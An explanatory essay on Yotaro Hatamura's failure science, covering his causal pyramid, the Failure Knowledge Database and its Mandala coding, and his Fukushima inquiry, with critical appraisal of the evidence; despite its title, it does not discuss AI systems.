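# Hatamura's failure science (shippaigaku) as a model for learning from AI accidents

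## What is failure science, and why did Hatamura think records of failure go unused?

Failure science (*shippaigaku*) is the study of how failures arise and how people can pass on and use the lessons. The mechanical engineer Yotaro Hatamura developed it while teaching design at the University of Tokyo, and explained it to general readers in his book *Shippaigaku no susume* ("An Invitation to Failure Science"; Kodansha, 2000). A Reuters report in Dawn (2011) describes him as a professor emeritus and head of the Association for the Study of Failure, which helps organisations learn from their mistakes. The Japanese government had just chosen him to lead its inquiry into the Fukushima nuclear accident. He has also sat on safety panels for Japan Airlines and the railway company JR West, according to *失敗学から見た運輸安全* ("Transport Safety Seen from Failure Science"; Hatamura, 2013), from a transport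 ministry symposium.

The subject has its roots in laboratory accidents. Takatsu's *「失敗学」に学ぶ* ("Learning from 'Failure Science'") retells two from the 2000 book. In one, a casting experiment went wrong and molten aluminium at 700 degrees poured over a student's head. In the other, a student carelessly touched hydrofluoric acid with a bare hand and had to choose between losing the finger and a course of calcium injections under the nail. Hatamura's laboratory passes on such stories with the real names of the people involved. The names make the stories have more impact and let listeners ask those people what happened. Using them also teaches newcomers that failure is nothing to hide.

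### What counts as a failure, and what causes it

Hatamura defines a failure as the undesired or unexpected result of an act that involved people. The historian Yoko Kato discussed this definition in a newspaper column three months after the tsunami of March 2011, *原発事故 失敗生かす* ("The Nuclear Accident: Putting Failure to Use") (Kato, 2011). She expected readers to find the word "failure" too light for a disaster with tens of thousands of dead, but she defended it because nobody believes that a natural disaster turns into a nuclear accident by itself. Something that people built and ran connects the two, and investigators have to look for it if the definition of failure requires human involvement.

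Engineers have usually applied the word "failure" to the object instead. In *Failure*, a doctoral thesis at Delft, Del Frate (2014) found many competing definitions, some about material that breaks and others about a device that stops doing its job. These definitions can conflict. In one investigation of car seat belts, experienced engineers described the push-buttons as failed yet still functioning. Hatamura avoids this problem, but his term covers almost anything. The classification in Hatamura (2005), *About Failure Mandalas*, can include global warming, the collapse of a public pension scheme, and near misses, in which no accident happened.

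Near misses matter to Hatamura because he thinks warning signs precede large failures. He borrows Heinrich's law from industrial safety, which holds that for every serious accident there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses. He applies the same ratio to design, so that for every failure that makes the newspapers, there are 29 that bring complaints and 300 occasions when an engineer felt that something was wrong but no customer complained. He reached the design figures by analogy, not by counting cases.

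Hatamura divides this broad category into good and bad failures. A good failure, which he calls a "blessing in disguise", comes from a phenomenon that nobody yet understood. His examples are the Tacoma Narrows bridge, the Comet jet airliner and the American cargo ships of the Second World War, which broke up in ways that taught engineers something new. He also counts the small failures through which a beginner grows. A bad failure repeats what others already knew, out of carelessness or misjudgment. Of the ten kinds of cause he lists, only "unknown cause" is nobody's responsibility, so most failures are unlikely to be good ones. A collapse that is a good failure the first time can be a bad one if it happens again because the knowledge didn't reach the people who needed it.

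An individual's mistake is seldom the whole cause of a failure. Hatamura arranges causes in a pyramid, with the individual's mistake at the bottom. Above it are a poorly run organisation, poor company management, neglect by government and politicians, and finally a social system that no longer fits its purpose. Takatsu gives the example of the dairy company Snow Brand, whose slack hygiene led to mass food poisoning in June 2000. People high in the pyramid push responsibility down out of fear for themselves, so an inquiry that stops at the first culprit has probably ended where his superiors wanted.

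Organisational structure is part of the reason records of failure go unused. Most organisations resemble a tree, in which orders pass efficiently from trunk to twig but hardly anything passes between branches. Takatsu retells the example of a failed H-II rocket whose designers had put heat-sensitive controls right beside the combustion chamber, although car makers had long known not to do this.

### How failure information decays

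Hatamura thinks that information about a failure spreads poorly even when nothing blocks it. People forget over time. Those involved conceal what they can, and those who retell the story reduce it to a phrase, change the cause to suit themselves or turn it into legend. The information that survives tends to stay in the department where the failure happened. In Dawn's report, Kenji Iino, vice chair of the Association for the Study of Failure, attributed the concealment to the importance of "face" in Japanese culture.

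Hatamura's example of forgetting was a stone at Aneyoshi, on the tsunami coast of Iwate, which warns people not to build houses below it. Kato takes the example from a book Hatamura published five years before the tsunami of March 2011, and remarks that such a warning is bound to weaken by the time it reaches the grandchildren. Aneyoshi turned out to be a poor example, because its people had built above the stone and the tsunami stopped short of their houses. Hatamura's example of distortion, the Chernobyl accident, holds up better. The Soviet government blamed operators who broke the rules. The reactor also had a structural flaw, but Western governments, afraid of anti-nuclear movements at home, let the Soviet explanation stand.

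In a 2013 slide, Hatamura showed how forgetting leads to another accident. Caution is high just after an accident, but indifference then spreads among engineers, and after about thirty years the chance of failure crosses a threshold and the next accident happens. The slide's curve is a sketch, not a plot of measurements. Elsewhere he says that large bridges collapse at roughly thirty-year intervals, and he gives nuclear power a twenty-year cycle.

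### The unused databases

Many organisations had already tried the obvious remedy of writing everything down. In September 2008, Hatamura explained to a workshop of psychologists in Yokohama why this had not worked. By then he was supervising the Failure Knowledge Database, a free public collection of cases. *失敗知識「共有」のためのデータベース* ("A Database for 'Sharing' Failure Knowledge"; Murakami and Hatamura, 2009) is the printed record of the session.

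Hatamura argued that a database helps people only if it gives them the content they want, when they want it, in the form they want. Most offer fixed content when nobody has asked for it, in a form that is hard to follow, and he blamed the professionals who build them to their own scheme. Suppose a designer has to get from a question A to an answer D by way of B and C. A builder who trusts in logic lays out every branch, which makes 125 routes if each of the three steps has five options. But Hatamura argued that someone who hears A often jumps straight to D and then checks backwards, through perhaps three possibilities and then two. If the database does not allow for this, users spend most of their energy learning the builder's structure before they find a single case.

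Large collections of failure records are even harder to use. Their builders assume that more is better and add every mishap they know of, until there are so many similar cases that nobody can tell which to read. Hatamura said most companies get stuck at around 10,000 entries. About five years before his talk, Japan's largest carmaker had about 800,000 and the second largest about 300,000. He said nobody used them, although the companies wanted to.

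Hatamura proposed a far smaller collection, with about 300 cases for a company, drawn from different fields and levels of detail, and about 30 for a single department. He thought everyone should share 10 of those, and that 3 are so basic that anyone who does not know them should lose their job. These figures are his judgments, not measurements. The 30, for instance, reflects his impression of how many failures even a good designer can explain in detail. He did not report how often the carmakers' databases were used or compare large collections with small ones. His own database then held about 1,200 cases, four times his figure for a company, though it served several industries.

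Others also noticed that records of failure went unused. *情報ｼｽﾃﾑ分野への失敗学の適用* (2005) ("Applying Failure Science to Information Systems"), by fifteen people from fourteen firms in a Fujitsu research group, describes trouble databases that staff at many companies do not use effectively and project reviews that have become a formality. This is testimony from practitioners who already liked Hatamura's ideas and did not survey anyone, but they worked in software rather than in the factories he knew.

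Shiro Murakami, the psychologist who spoke alongside Hatamura, pointed out that nobody could use a small collection to work out what share of collisions at junctions involved speeding. Hatamura agreed that a government needs statistics to plan its roads, but he objected to people expecting drivers to learn what to watch for from the same statistics.

### Learning apart from blame

Records of failure go unused partly because of the purpose they are written for. People mostly examine a failure to find out who was at fault, which Hatamura said requires a factual account (Murakami and Hatamura), whereas readers who want to learn from a failure need an account they can absorb. He therefore considered each database entry a created work, in which the facts are raw material and the compiler may add conjecture and even invention where facts are missing.

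A second reason to avoid blame is that only the people involved can say what they were thinking and feeling when they acted. Kato explains that an investigator needs this subjective information, and she compares it to a vaccine against later accidents. The Fujitsu group observed that someone who has failed badly wants to hide the failure or get away from it, so it told its interviewers to show sympathy and never to reproach the person. It also asked the person to write an account within 48 hours, before memory began to shift. In the group's trial interviews, causes that the person had not seen before emerged once a second note-taker was drawing the events on a whiteboard as the person talked.

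Hatamura treats blame as secondary but does not abolish it. He has proposed that Japan adopt plea bargaining and punitive damages, which suggests that he still cares about liability. Kato argues that once an account of a failure reads as a connected whole, an outsider can spot its contradictions and so find what the people involved left out, knowingly or not.

Letting compilers invent material is harder to defend. It fits poorly with his laboratory's use of real names, since a listener who asks the person named may learn that the compiler made up the motive. Nobody can safely use a record that contains conjecture to settle responsibility, so an organisation that wants both learning and accountability will have to keep two accounts of the same event.

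### Do people reject cases?

When someone at the workshop asked what he meant by knowledge, Hatamura said that nobody takes in a case, however well it is told, because listeners think they are different. But he said that people who truly need the general lesson absorb it at once, fifty or a hundred of them together, and each connects it to cases of their own. This holds only for people who are already trying to understand why things fail. For others, he compared it to adding water to dried squid, which does not turn it back into a squid. He calls the general lesson "failure knowledge" and the step of drawing it out of a case "knowledge formulation" (*chishikika*).

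Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with his own laboratory's practice of telling newcomers raw cases because they made an impression. Independent research also supports it only partly. Nagayoshi (2023), in *「失敗からの学び」の阻害要因の克服* ("Overcoming the Obstacles to 'Learning from Failure'"), reports on a five-year project on Japanese owner-run manufacturers. As Hatamura would expect, few organisations are good at learning from failure. But in organisations that practise it a great deal, people who had personally been told failure stories or ways to prevent failures tended to pass on the same kinds of things to their colleagues. So telling people personally does convey something, but it is unclear how much of that comes from the stories, because Nagayoshi's finding combines them with preventive advice, which is closer to Hatamura's general lesson.

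Evidence from disaster training goes against Hatamura more directly. The Cabinet Office's *防災ボランティア活動の反省・教訓と活動への反映* (2006) ("Reflections and Lessons from Disaster Volunteering, and Their Use") describes a course for local officials built on first-person accounts. In one, a welfare official in Kobe recalls carrying bodies into a gymnasium after the 1995 earthquake, when 7 of his office's 39 staff had made it to work by noon. The organisers judged the course very effective, partly because the stories were easy to follow, often surprising, and told by fellow officials, so readers felt the same could happen to them instead of thinking "I'm different". But this was the organisers' own judgement, and there was no control group. The participants also drew out lessons individually, compared them in groups and wrote them into their existing manuals, so the readers were doing the knowledge formulation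 themselves.

The other half of the claim, that people readily absorb the general lesson, also needs qualifying. The Fujitsu group complained that nobody could tell from a maxim in an earlier handbook, roughly "do your own research, steadily", what had gone wrong or what to do. The maxim scored 20 out of 100 on the group's own scale. A version telling readers that they know their company's business best and should not lightly leave its analysis to others scored 100. The scale deducts points for abstract wording, so it partly determined this result, and the group did not test whether readers remembered the better version.

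Hatamura's claim is most plausible for an engineer who reads about an accident in another industry, where it is easy to feel different, and least plausible for people who do the same job. In either case, the reader has to recognize that two situations are alike. *失敗学* ("Failure Science"), a University of Tokyo lecture (Nakao, 2012), treats noticing similarity as central. Masayuki Nakao thought this habit would not take hold among makers of software and information devices because, he told his students, they cannot rely on mature technology and do not look back at the past.

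## How does the Failure Knowledge Database turn an accident into a lesson, and did it work?

Hatamura designed the Failure Knowledge Database to help engineers notice when an old accident resembles their own work. It grew out of a study group of 19 businesspeople, academics and officials formed under the education and science ministry in August 2000, according to a Korean summary of the group's report, *실패 지식의 활용* ("Using Failure Knowledge"). The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), a government body, initially planned three linked databases. *Construction of "Failure and Knowledge Database"* (Kawamura and Obara, 2000) outlines one for case reports, one for the facts in those reports, and one for the knowledge that specialists drew from them. JST described a trial version in *Failure Knowledge Database (Trial)* (2003) and opened the public one on 23 March 2005.

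In *Structure of Failure Knowledge Database and Case Expression*, Hatamura, Iino and colleagues (2003) proposed a fixed structure for each case and a more striking way to present it than earlier databases used.

### Writing up the case

An entry needs at least six items. The first four describe what went wrong (the incident), how it developed (the sequence), what the writer presumes caused it (the cause), and what people did about it (the response). The fifth, an overview, combines these four. The sixth, the knowledge formulation, puts the lesson in a form other people can use.

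Murakami and Hatamura reprint an entry about a road tanker carrying 15 tonnes of liquid nitrogen. On a national road, a welded joint on one of the tanker's small branch pipes broke and gas escaped. The driver saw white vapour in his mirror, stopped and called for instructions. The people handling the leak let pressure out of the inner tank and hammered a plug into the break. Because of a design fault, the valve on the pipe shook as the tanker drove, until the metal failed from fatigue. Engineers then secured the pipe with brackets and modified five other tankers of the same type. The entry also advises firms to set up checks at the design, manufacturing and inspection stages. Another engineer could copy the brackets, but the advice about checks would suit almost any entry in the database.

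By 2008 Hatamura thought readers couldn't absorb a case without its background. If an entry records only that workers skipped an inspection, readers wonder how anyone could be so stupid and decide that the case has nothing to do with them. They are less likely to dismiss it if they learn that an order was due and nobody had time to inspect. He also wanted entries to cover what happened next, since people naturally ask, and to include interviews with those involved and an account of the harm to society. He said an entry on mad cow disease should describe how half of Japan's barbecue restaurants went out of business, and how Japanese beef, once too expensive to sell, later sold at high prices because it was Japanese.

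### Why cause and action are separate

Hatamura describes an accident as a chain of cause, human action and result, which he calls a scenario. Most accident reports go straight from cause to result, but he includes the action because a cause can be present without any accident following. *About Failure Mandalas* (Hatamura, 2005) gives two examples. In one, someone carelessly forgets to turn off a switch and a fire starts. In the other, someone looks to one side, doesn't turn in time and runs into a wall. Both accidents follow the same scenario, in which carelessness leads a person to omit something and a bad event follows.

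Separating the action changes what belongs under "cause". Hatamura wanted writers to put something close to a background factor there, instead of the direct mechanical cause, and to put the person's judgment and behaviour under "action". Nakao, who was in charge of the database's mechanical engineering cases, gives the example of a car crash in *失敗知識データベースの活用* ("Using the Failure Knowledge Database") (Nakao, 2008). News reports give running a stop sign as the cause, but he classes it as an action. To find the cause, an investigator has to keep asking why. The driver didn't stop because he hadn't noticed the line, and he hadn't noticed it because a cold and a fever had left him in a daze. The cause is therefore poor health, but only the driver knows this, and he may keep it to himself. Nakao says the editors asked for the action as well because investigators can analyse it even when the person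 involved won't talk.

### The three Mandalas

Writers code the scenario's causes, actions and results with terms from three Failure Mandalas, one for each. Hatamura named the mandalas after Buddhist representations of the universe. The Cause Mandala has 10 general terms in its inner ring and 27 specific ones in the next. Hatamura groups the general terms by who is responsible.

| Who is responsible | General cause | Specific causes |
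| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Unknown cause | Unknown phenomenon; abnormal phenomenon |
| Individual | Ignorance | Insufficient knowledge; disregard of tradition |
| Individual | Carelessness | Insufficient understanding; insufficient precaution; fatigue or poor health |
| Individual | Ignorance of procedure | Insufficient communication; disregard of procedure |
| Individual | Misjudgment | Narrow outlook; misunderstanding; misperception; misjudgment of situation |
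| Individual | Insufficient analysis or research | Insufficient practice; insufficient prior research; insufficient study of the environment |
| Neither individual nor organisation | Poor response to change in environment | Change in environment; change in economic factors |
| Organisation | Poor concept | Poor authority structure; poor organisation; poor strategy or concept |
| Organisation | Poor value perception | Difference in culture; poor organisational culture; poor safety awareness |
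| Organisation | Organisational problems | Inflexible management structure; poor management; poor staff |

The Action Mandala has 10 general and 24 specific terms. Three of the general terms cover work on objects: planning and design, production, and usage. The other seven cover human behaviour, and most of them separate what people do routinely from what they do when circumstances change. Because design counts as an action, the action in a scenario can come years before the accident, as with the tanker's pipe. The Result Mandala has 10 general and 29 specific terms, which include malfunction, breakage, injury, damage to society, and harm that hasn't happened yet.

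Hatamura's team at first expected the arrangement to work only for causes in mechanical engineering. They later found that all three Mandalas could cover any field, and left a third ring open for terms specific to one field. Osamu Saito applied the method well outside engineering in *自然再生事業とバイオマス利用事業の失敗事例の収集と要因解析* ("Collecting and Analysing Failures in Nature Restoration and Biomass Projects"). He gathered failures from publications and from interviews with 14 specialists and practitioners, built a Mandala for the two kinds of project, and drew seven lessons for other regions.

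Hatamura compares the use of a Mandala to a spiral staircase. The writer climbs from the concrete details at the rim to an abstract scenario at the centre, and the reader descends from that scenario to the details of their own work. The writer can do the first part in advance and record it in the database, but readers have to apply the scenario to their work themselves.

### The overturning truck

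The 2009 record of the workshop includes a fully coded example, in which a worker ran after a truck and died when it overturned on him. The writer began with the general cause "carelessness", narrowed it to "insufficient precaution" and added the third-level term "worker carelessness". Next come two actions, one narrowed from "usage" to "operation/use" and then to "operating or driving a machine", and the other from "non-regular action" to "emergency action". The result, the worker's death, is classified under bodily harm in the Result Mandala.

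In the entry, these keywords run from top left to bottom right in what Hatamura calls a diagonal diagram. Each line down is a further step, and each move to the right is a later point in time. Double lines separate the cause, the actions and the result. Hatamura said people take in words arranged this way more easily than words in a column or a row, though he could only guess why.

The empty corners of the diagram leave room for a one-line lesson and a simple drawing. In his guide, Hatamura forbids excerpts from blueprints and combinations of computer icons because detail slows the reader down. He said each drawing took three to five attempts.

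The truck example also shows how much the coding can leave out. All three cause keywords concern the worker, although Hatamura puts the individual's mistake at the bottom of his pyramid of causes. They don't explain why anyone had to run after a truck or why it overturned. The background section might, but an engineer who searched the scenarios for organisational causes wouldn't find this case.

### Finding a case

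Users could search by keyword, scenario, category or picture. Scenario searches used the terms in the Mandalas. The categories included academic fields, company departments, substances, machines and physical phenomena, and some collected the cases that people in a given line of work must know. To search by picture, users looked through the drawings. Hatamura said people can tell pictures apart more than ten times as fast as text, so someone could find the relevant cases among 1,200 within an hour. He gave no data for this. He also said that few people visited when the database offered only keyword and scenario searches, and that visits rose sharply after his team added categories and again after it added pictures, but gave no visitor numbers.

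Murakami demonstrated the scenario search at the workshop. He started from an accident at a municipal swimming pool, where a pump intake had sucked someone in, and picked three keywords from its scenario. Two were about poor values and poor organisational management, and the third, which the printed record garbles, was probably "non-regular action". A search for all three returned 27 cases, including a subway fire, the falsification of buildings' earthquake resistance, an accident during a demolition, the death of a rescue worker hit by a train, and the SARS epidemic. Murakami expected that nobody would have connected these cases beforehand, and argued that a pool operator might learn from them about running an organisation.

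The search narrowed the collection to 27 cases, about 2% of the total. But it found them because writers had given them the same labels, and Murakami didn't show that a remedy from any of them would have made the pool safer.

Most users weren't looking for unexpected connections anyway. In a survey that Nakao describes, many had a particular accident in mind from the start, such as the sinking of the Titanic. Japan for Sustainability's *Science and Technology Failure Database Opened on the Web* (2005) lists the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and the cover-ups at nuclear power plants among the most visited cases. Nakao thought engineers wanted to know the risks in the machine they had designed. They would want to type in "iron", "rust", "moisture" and "paint" and get an exact answer about rustproofing. Hatamura had wanted a small collection so that people would use it, but about a thousand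 cases spread over four fields were too few to give engineers such answers.

### Do the scenario and the picture convey the case?

Hatamura's team tested the two forms of presentation and published the results in 2004. They showed 34 people the diagonal diagram for a night-shift accident in which someone left a valve open and a tank overflowed, and asked them to draw it. The team checked each drawing for four elements. The valve appeared in 94% of them, the overflowing tank in 91%, the failure to close the valve in 82% and the lone person on patrol in 53%, an average of 80%.

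In the reverse test, 47 people saw only a drawing and had to write the scenario. The drawing showed a maintenance engineer who had climbed over a safety fence to watch a robot move, because going through the door would have stopped it. An operator who hadn't noticed him started the robot, and it killed him. Almost everyone (98%) identified bodily injury as the result, but only 55% gave the ignored procedure as a cause and 32% the poor running of the organisation. For the two action terms, 43% and 40% identified them, and the average over all five terms was 54%.

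At the workshop four years later, Hatamura said that people in such experiments produce roughly the same thing in either direction. The figures don't support this for pictures, which conveyed the injury well but its causes poorly. The 2004 analysis concluded that the diagram conveys a case more accurately and that a drawing can't effectively show more general causes or abstract background information.

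Even the better result is only modest evidence that the diagram helps, because the diagram contained the words "valve" and "tank overflow", and people read carefully when they know they will have to draw something. The team didn't compare the diagram with an ordinary paragraph, or test whether anyone remembered the case later or recognised it in their own work.

### Nakao's more concrete scenarios

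Nakao liked the database but doubted that engineers could learn what to do from its general terms. He remarked that knowing ignorance is common doesn't suddenly make anyone wiser. He counted the causes that writers had chosen for 1,136 cases and found 2,356, or about two per case. Writers had chosen a cause related to an engineer's technical judgment in 94% of cases, an organisational cause in 73%, and carelessness or disregard of procedure in 41%.

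Nakao's example is the JR West derailment at Amagasaki. The Action Mandala classifies it as an erroneous operation during regular running, which suggests telling drivers to obey the speed limit. Nakao thought a device that automatically brakes a speeding train would be far more reliable, and two private railways running alongside the line had already developed one. He doubted that an ordinary user who looked up "erroneous operation" would think of such a device.

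Nakao therefore used nearly 200 accidents to extract a more concrete set of 41 scenarios, from brittle fracture to terrorism, for his book *Shippai hyakusen* ("One Hundred Selected Failures"). He first checked the scenarios against accidents of his own, then in 2007 against 203 risks that 90 mechanical engineers saw in their work. Language-processing software matched 163 of these risks, or 80%, to the scenarios. Fatigue fracture, corrosion, poor balance and poor communication came up most often, and Nakao was surprised to find ten risks from dust and animals, such as rats gnawing through cables.

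A match at this level more readily suggests a remedy, such as a baked-on coating to prevent corrosion. But the check measured only whether the scenarios cover what engineers worry about, and because 35 of the 41 are technical, mechanical engineers were the people whose worries were most likely to fit. Nakao inferred that engineers could reduce a risk by studying the matching case, but he didn't follow up to see whether they did.

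### Statistics and conjecture

Hatamura accepted Murakami's objection that the database can't support statistics. Murakami described this weakness as a trade-off for the database's breadth. Because it has few cases on any one topic, users come across cases from other topics, but they can't use it to prove that a countermeasure works.

Nakao found that only 4% of the cases had an unknown cause, and he concluded that the other 96% were old failures that had already happened somewhere in the world. This fits Hatamura's view that most failures repeat what others already knew. But Nakao also says the writers deliberately picked accidents for which engineers were responsible. The 96% therefore reflects their selection and their judgment in hindsight, and can't be used to estimate what share of all accidents are repeats.

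The second objection is to Hatamura letting writers add conjecture. He defended this by citing the official accident records on the internet, which include only the information required by a standard form. Even when someone has died, he said, nobody can use the record. A psychology teacher in the audience, who sometimes told students to read novels about love and jealousy instead of theory, asked whether he meant that invented stories persuade people better than real cases, and real cases better than statistics. Hatamura replied that this was almost exactly his view, but that statistics were still needed.

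This addresses whether a guess is persuasive, but the greater danger is that a persuasive guess is wrong. If a writer invents a tired operator to explain an accident caused by a misleading label on a valve, readers will guard against tiredness instead of misleading labels. Hatamura's six items label the cause "presumed", which is a fair warning, but they don't show which other parts of the story are guesses.

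Some of the search terms also rest on conjecture. Nakao says writers added poor values or poor management as causes when they felt that colleagues had cared little about safety or that a boss had hinted at cutting costs. Murakami's search relied on those two terms, so some of his 27 connections may link one writer's impression to another's.

### Use since 2005

The database hardly grew after it became public. It held 1,135 cases in May 2005, according to Japan for Sustainability, and Nakao counted 1,136 three years later. Hatamura's figure of about 1,200 in September 2008 may be rounded. He said companies often asked to add their own failures to the database's structure to create a tailor-made version, but the rules for publicly funded projects had so far prevented it.

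The database drew some interest abroad. *Failure Knowledge Database* (2008), a post on an American blog about dust explosions, called it an excellent resource and favored creating one for the United States, but questioned who would enter the data and whether manufacturers would give up such secrets. *The other FAIL blog* (2015), a post on the community site MetaFilter, pointed readers to an English collection of 100 cases that was then still online.

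JST was still running the database in September 2008. Hatamura's guide to the Mandalas is now on the website of the Association for the Study of Failure, which suggests the association has taken over the material. The date JST stopped running the database is unclear.

Nobody appears to have measured whether the database led to fewer repeated accidents. Hatamura cited rising visits as a sign that people had come to value it, but the most visited cases were famous disasters, which people may look up out of curiosity. Measuring the effect on accidents would require comparing similar firms with and without the database over many years, because serious accidents are rare at any one firm. An easier test would be to give designers a new drawing and count how many hazards they found in it with and without the database.

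## What happened when Hatamura led the Fukushima inquiry?

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the power grid, and a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded its switchboards and most of its emergency power supplies. The operators could no longer cool three of the reactors, and the fuel inside them melted. Hydrogen from the overheated fuel blew up reactor buildings. According to Hatamura (2021), in *Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Power Accident*, first published in Japanese in 2013, more of the radioactive material escaped through damage to the vessels around the fuel than through the explosions. About 160,000 people had to leave their homes.

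### The committee and its rule on blame

The cabinet created the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations on 24 May 2011 to find the causes of the accident and of the damage, and to recommend ways to prevent a repetition. Prime Minister Naoto Kan nominated its ten members, with Hatamura as chair. The committee's *Final Report* (2012) lists a radiation scientist and a diplomat among the other members. Officials from various ministries staffed the secretariat, and eight outside experts assisted them.

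The committee had no legal power to make anyone talk, so it interviewed people only with their consent. It still interviewed 772 people, including Kan and members of his cabinet, for a total of about 1,479 hours. It issued an interim report on 26 December 2011 and its final report on 23 July 2012.

Hatamura listed eight principles in his *Inaugural Message from the Chairperson of the Investigation Committee on the Accident* (2011). Under these principles, the committee would follow his approach and write a report that could stand up to criticism a hundred years later. The committee did not aim to pursue individual responsibility, which put into practice his separation of learning from blame.

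He hoped the rule would get people to talk about their state of mind. In Frontline's *Yotaro Hatamura* (2012), an interview for American television, he said the inquiry's interviewers asked each person the same questions about what they had seen, thought and felt, then pieced the accounts together. He said nobody refused to answer, hid anything or lied, citing the lack of inconsistencies as evidence. That is weak evidence, because colleagues who have worked together for years and discussed the accident can agree on an incomplete story. But operators did describe in detail their own mistaken beliefs about the reactors, which they might well have kept from a prosecutor.

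The rule also had a drawback. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had never planned for a total loss of power, because the government had stated that nobody needed to consider one. Hatamura told Frontline that this was not the responsibility of TEPCO or anyone. In the same interview, he said the biggest question he had left was who had made that decision and what they were thinking. His inquiry was badly placed to answer it, because it had given up pursuing responsibility and couldn't compel witnesses.

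### What the committee found

Geologists had found traces of a giant tsunami, the Jogan tsunami of 869, and warned TEPCO that ignoring it would be dangerous. Hatamura thought the company disregarded them partly because people don't see what they don't want to see. He also thought Japanese institutions trust documents more than layers of sediment, but this explanation fits less well, since a court chronicle from 901 describes the Jogan tsunami. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It inspected machine parts thoroughly but never asked operators what they would do if a tsunami hit.

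Hatamura argued that watertight buildings would have been enough to protect the Fukushima plant, without an enormous sea wall. Further down the coast, the operator of the Tokai Daini plant had raised a barrier to 6.1 metres only about six months before the tsunami, which reached 5.4 metres there.

The operators at Fukushima had trained only for situations somebody had foreseen. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which cools the reactor by circulating water without pumps. Its valves were shut, but everyone acted as if they were open, because nobody at the plant had ever run the device. A faulty gauge then showed water covering the fuel when the level had already dropped, and people realised what was happening only after radiation had leaked. At Unit 3, the staff shut down a working emergency cooling system before making sure its replacement would work. TEPCO wrote in its internal documents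 that the system "stopped", but Hatamura's team established that a person had stopped it, which is the kind of human action his scenarios are meant to bring out.

He also objected to the phrase "total loss of power". Some diesel generators had survived, but the flooded switchboards couldn't pass the current on. People who took the phrase literally thought they could save the plant by bringing in a power source, but that didn't work.

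The evacuation went badly too. A government system called SPEEDI forecast where radioactive material would drift, but its forecasts required data on how much was escaping, and 23 of the 24 monitoring posts were not working. Its staff could still have told people which way the wind was blowing, but nobody thought to, and some residents fled into the path of the heaviest fallout. The emergency centre near the plant had no protection against radiation, so the officials who gathered there had to leave. At Futaba hospital, many patients who should not have been moved died because of the evacuation.

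Hatamura also recorded successes. After a 2007 earthquake broke buried fire pipes at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the company built fire pipes into the buildings at Fukushima and connected them to the reactors' cooling water. During the accident, workers pumped water through these pipes, and others took batteries from their own cars to run the instruments. Hatamura believed that without the pipes, the vessels would probably have burst and made eastern Japan uninhabitable.

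### Planning backwards from the disaster

Hatamura ended the final report with seven lessons of his own, which he summarised in *Comments at the Press Conference by Chairperson of the Committee Dr. Hatamura* (2012). He expected the separate events and analyses to be forgotten within a century, and thought only general knowledge would survive. This is knowledge formulation applied to a national disaster, and it has the weakness that Nakao found in the database. "Consider every possibility and make full preparations" is too general for an engineer to act on. Other lessons are more pointed. One is that creating a framework doesn't make it work, as SPEEDI and the emergency centre had shown. Another is that things people consider possible happen, and so do things they consider impossible. The second half came from André-Claude Lacoste, the head of the French nuclear regulator, whom the committee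 had consulted.

Hatamura's most useful idea is a method he calls inverse planning. Engineers normally start from a working plant and plan for the faults that might disturb it, so they miss whatever they fail to imagine. Hatamura wanted them also to assume that the disaster has happened, work back to the events that could have led to it, and prepare to limit the damage. A planner at Fukushima who started by assuming that the switchboards were under water would not have needed to predict the height of a tsunami. Hatamura's 2013 slides include inverse planning among the basic tools for preventing failures, along with an exercise in which people vary the conditions and ask what would follow.

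The objection is that nobody can prepare for everything. Kingston (2012), in *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis*, recounts how Haruki Madarame, an expert witness for another utility, was asked in court in 2007 about both backup generators failing together. He replied, "If we took all these possibilities into account, we could never build anything." He later chaired Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, and after the accident he told parliament that Japan had wasted its time on excuses for not meeting international standards. Inverse planning partly answers the objection, because many causes lead to the same few disastrous states, such as a reactor without cooling. It doesn't settle how much to spend on preparing for each state.

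Hatamura also thought investigators should look for the "passage to success", the choices that would have led to a better outcome at each stage. For Fukushima, he suggested releasing the pressure very early and forcing in water. He stressed that this was his personal opinion, and that nobody could have made the decision, because people in an industry that had promised safety could not bring themselves to release radiation.

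To test such hypotheses, Hatamura had made replicating parts of the accident by experiment a principle of the inquiry. Radiation kept investigators away from the reactors. After the inquiry, he was still asking for a simulation to reproduce the accident event by event, according to a report by JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, on his talk to Japan's Atomic Energy Commission.

### Does a technology need 200 years of failures?

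In the same talk, Hatamura said that any field takes about 200 years to go through enough failures for people to understand it. He derived the figure from the history of boilers. They became practical in the early nineteenth century and killed more people as pressures rose, until regulations, better materials and welding made them safer. In 1942 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) lowered the required safety factor, the margin by which a boiler must be stronger than its load, from 5 to 4. He said no severe boiler accidents had happened since. ASME lowered the factor again, to 3.5, in 1998. By this measure nuclear power, with about 60 years of operation and three severe accidents, had about 140 years to go.

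The 200-year figure is little more than an analogy. Hatamura compared boilers with trains, cars and aeroplanes, but the span depends on which events are chosen as its start and end. Counting from the early nineteenth century to 1942 gives well under 200 years. Airlines became very safe within a century of the first powered flight. Years are also a poor measure of experience, since a thousand boilers produce more failures in a year than ten reactors do.

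He argued that an industry can shorten the period by learning from other industries, and this argument doesn't depend on the number. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, for example, had buried its emergency pipes, which chemical plants never do because leaks would go unseen. The improved pipes at Fukushima show how much a lesson can help once people apply it. But TEPCO took that lesson from an accident at one of its own plants, which is easier than learning from the chemical industry.

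### The Diet commission

In autumn 2011 Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed a law to create its own commission, separate from the committee the cabinet had chosen. Its chair was Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan, and one of its ten members was a local resident. The law gave the commission the authority to demand evidence. It questioned witnesses in public and streamed its sessions live, with English interpretation. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the commission held 900 hours of hearings and three town hall meetings, visited 12 affected municipalities, and surveyed evacuees and plant workers.

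The commission reported in July 2012, a few weeks before Hatamura. It called the accident "manmade", while Hatamura had told Frontline only that it was manmade in certain respects. In a passage reprinted in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and said they had "betrayed the nation's right to be safe from nuclear accidents". But it traced the root causes to organisations and regulation rather than to any individual's competence. Even with its powers and harsher language, it reached roughly the same level of Hatamura's pyramid of causes.

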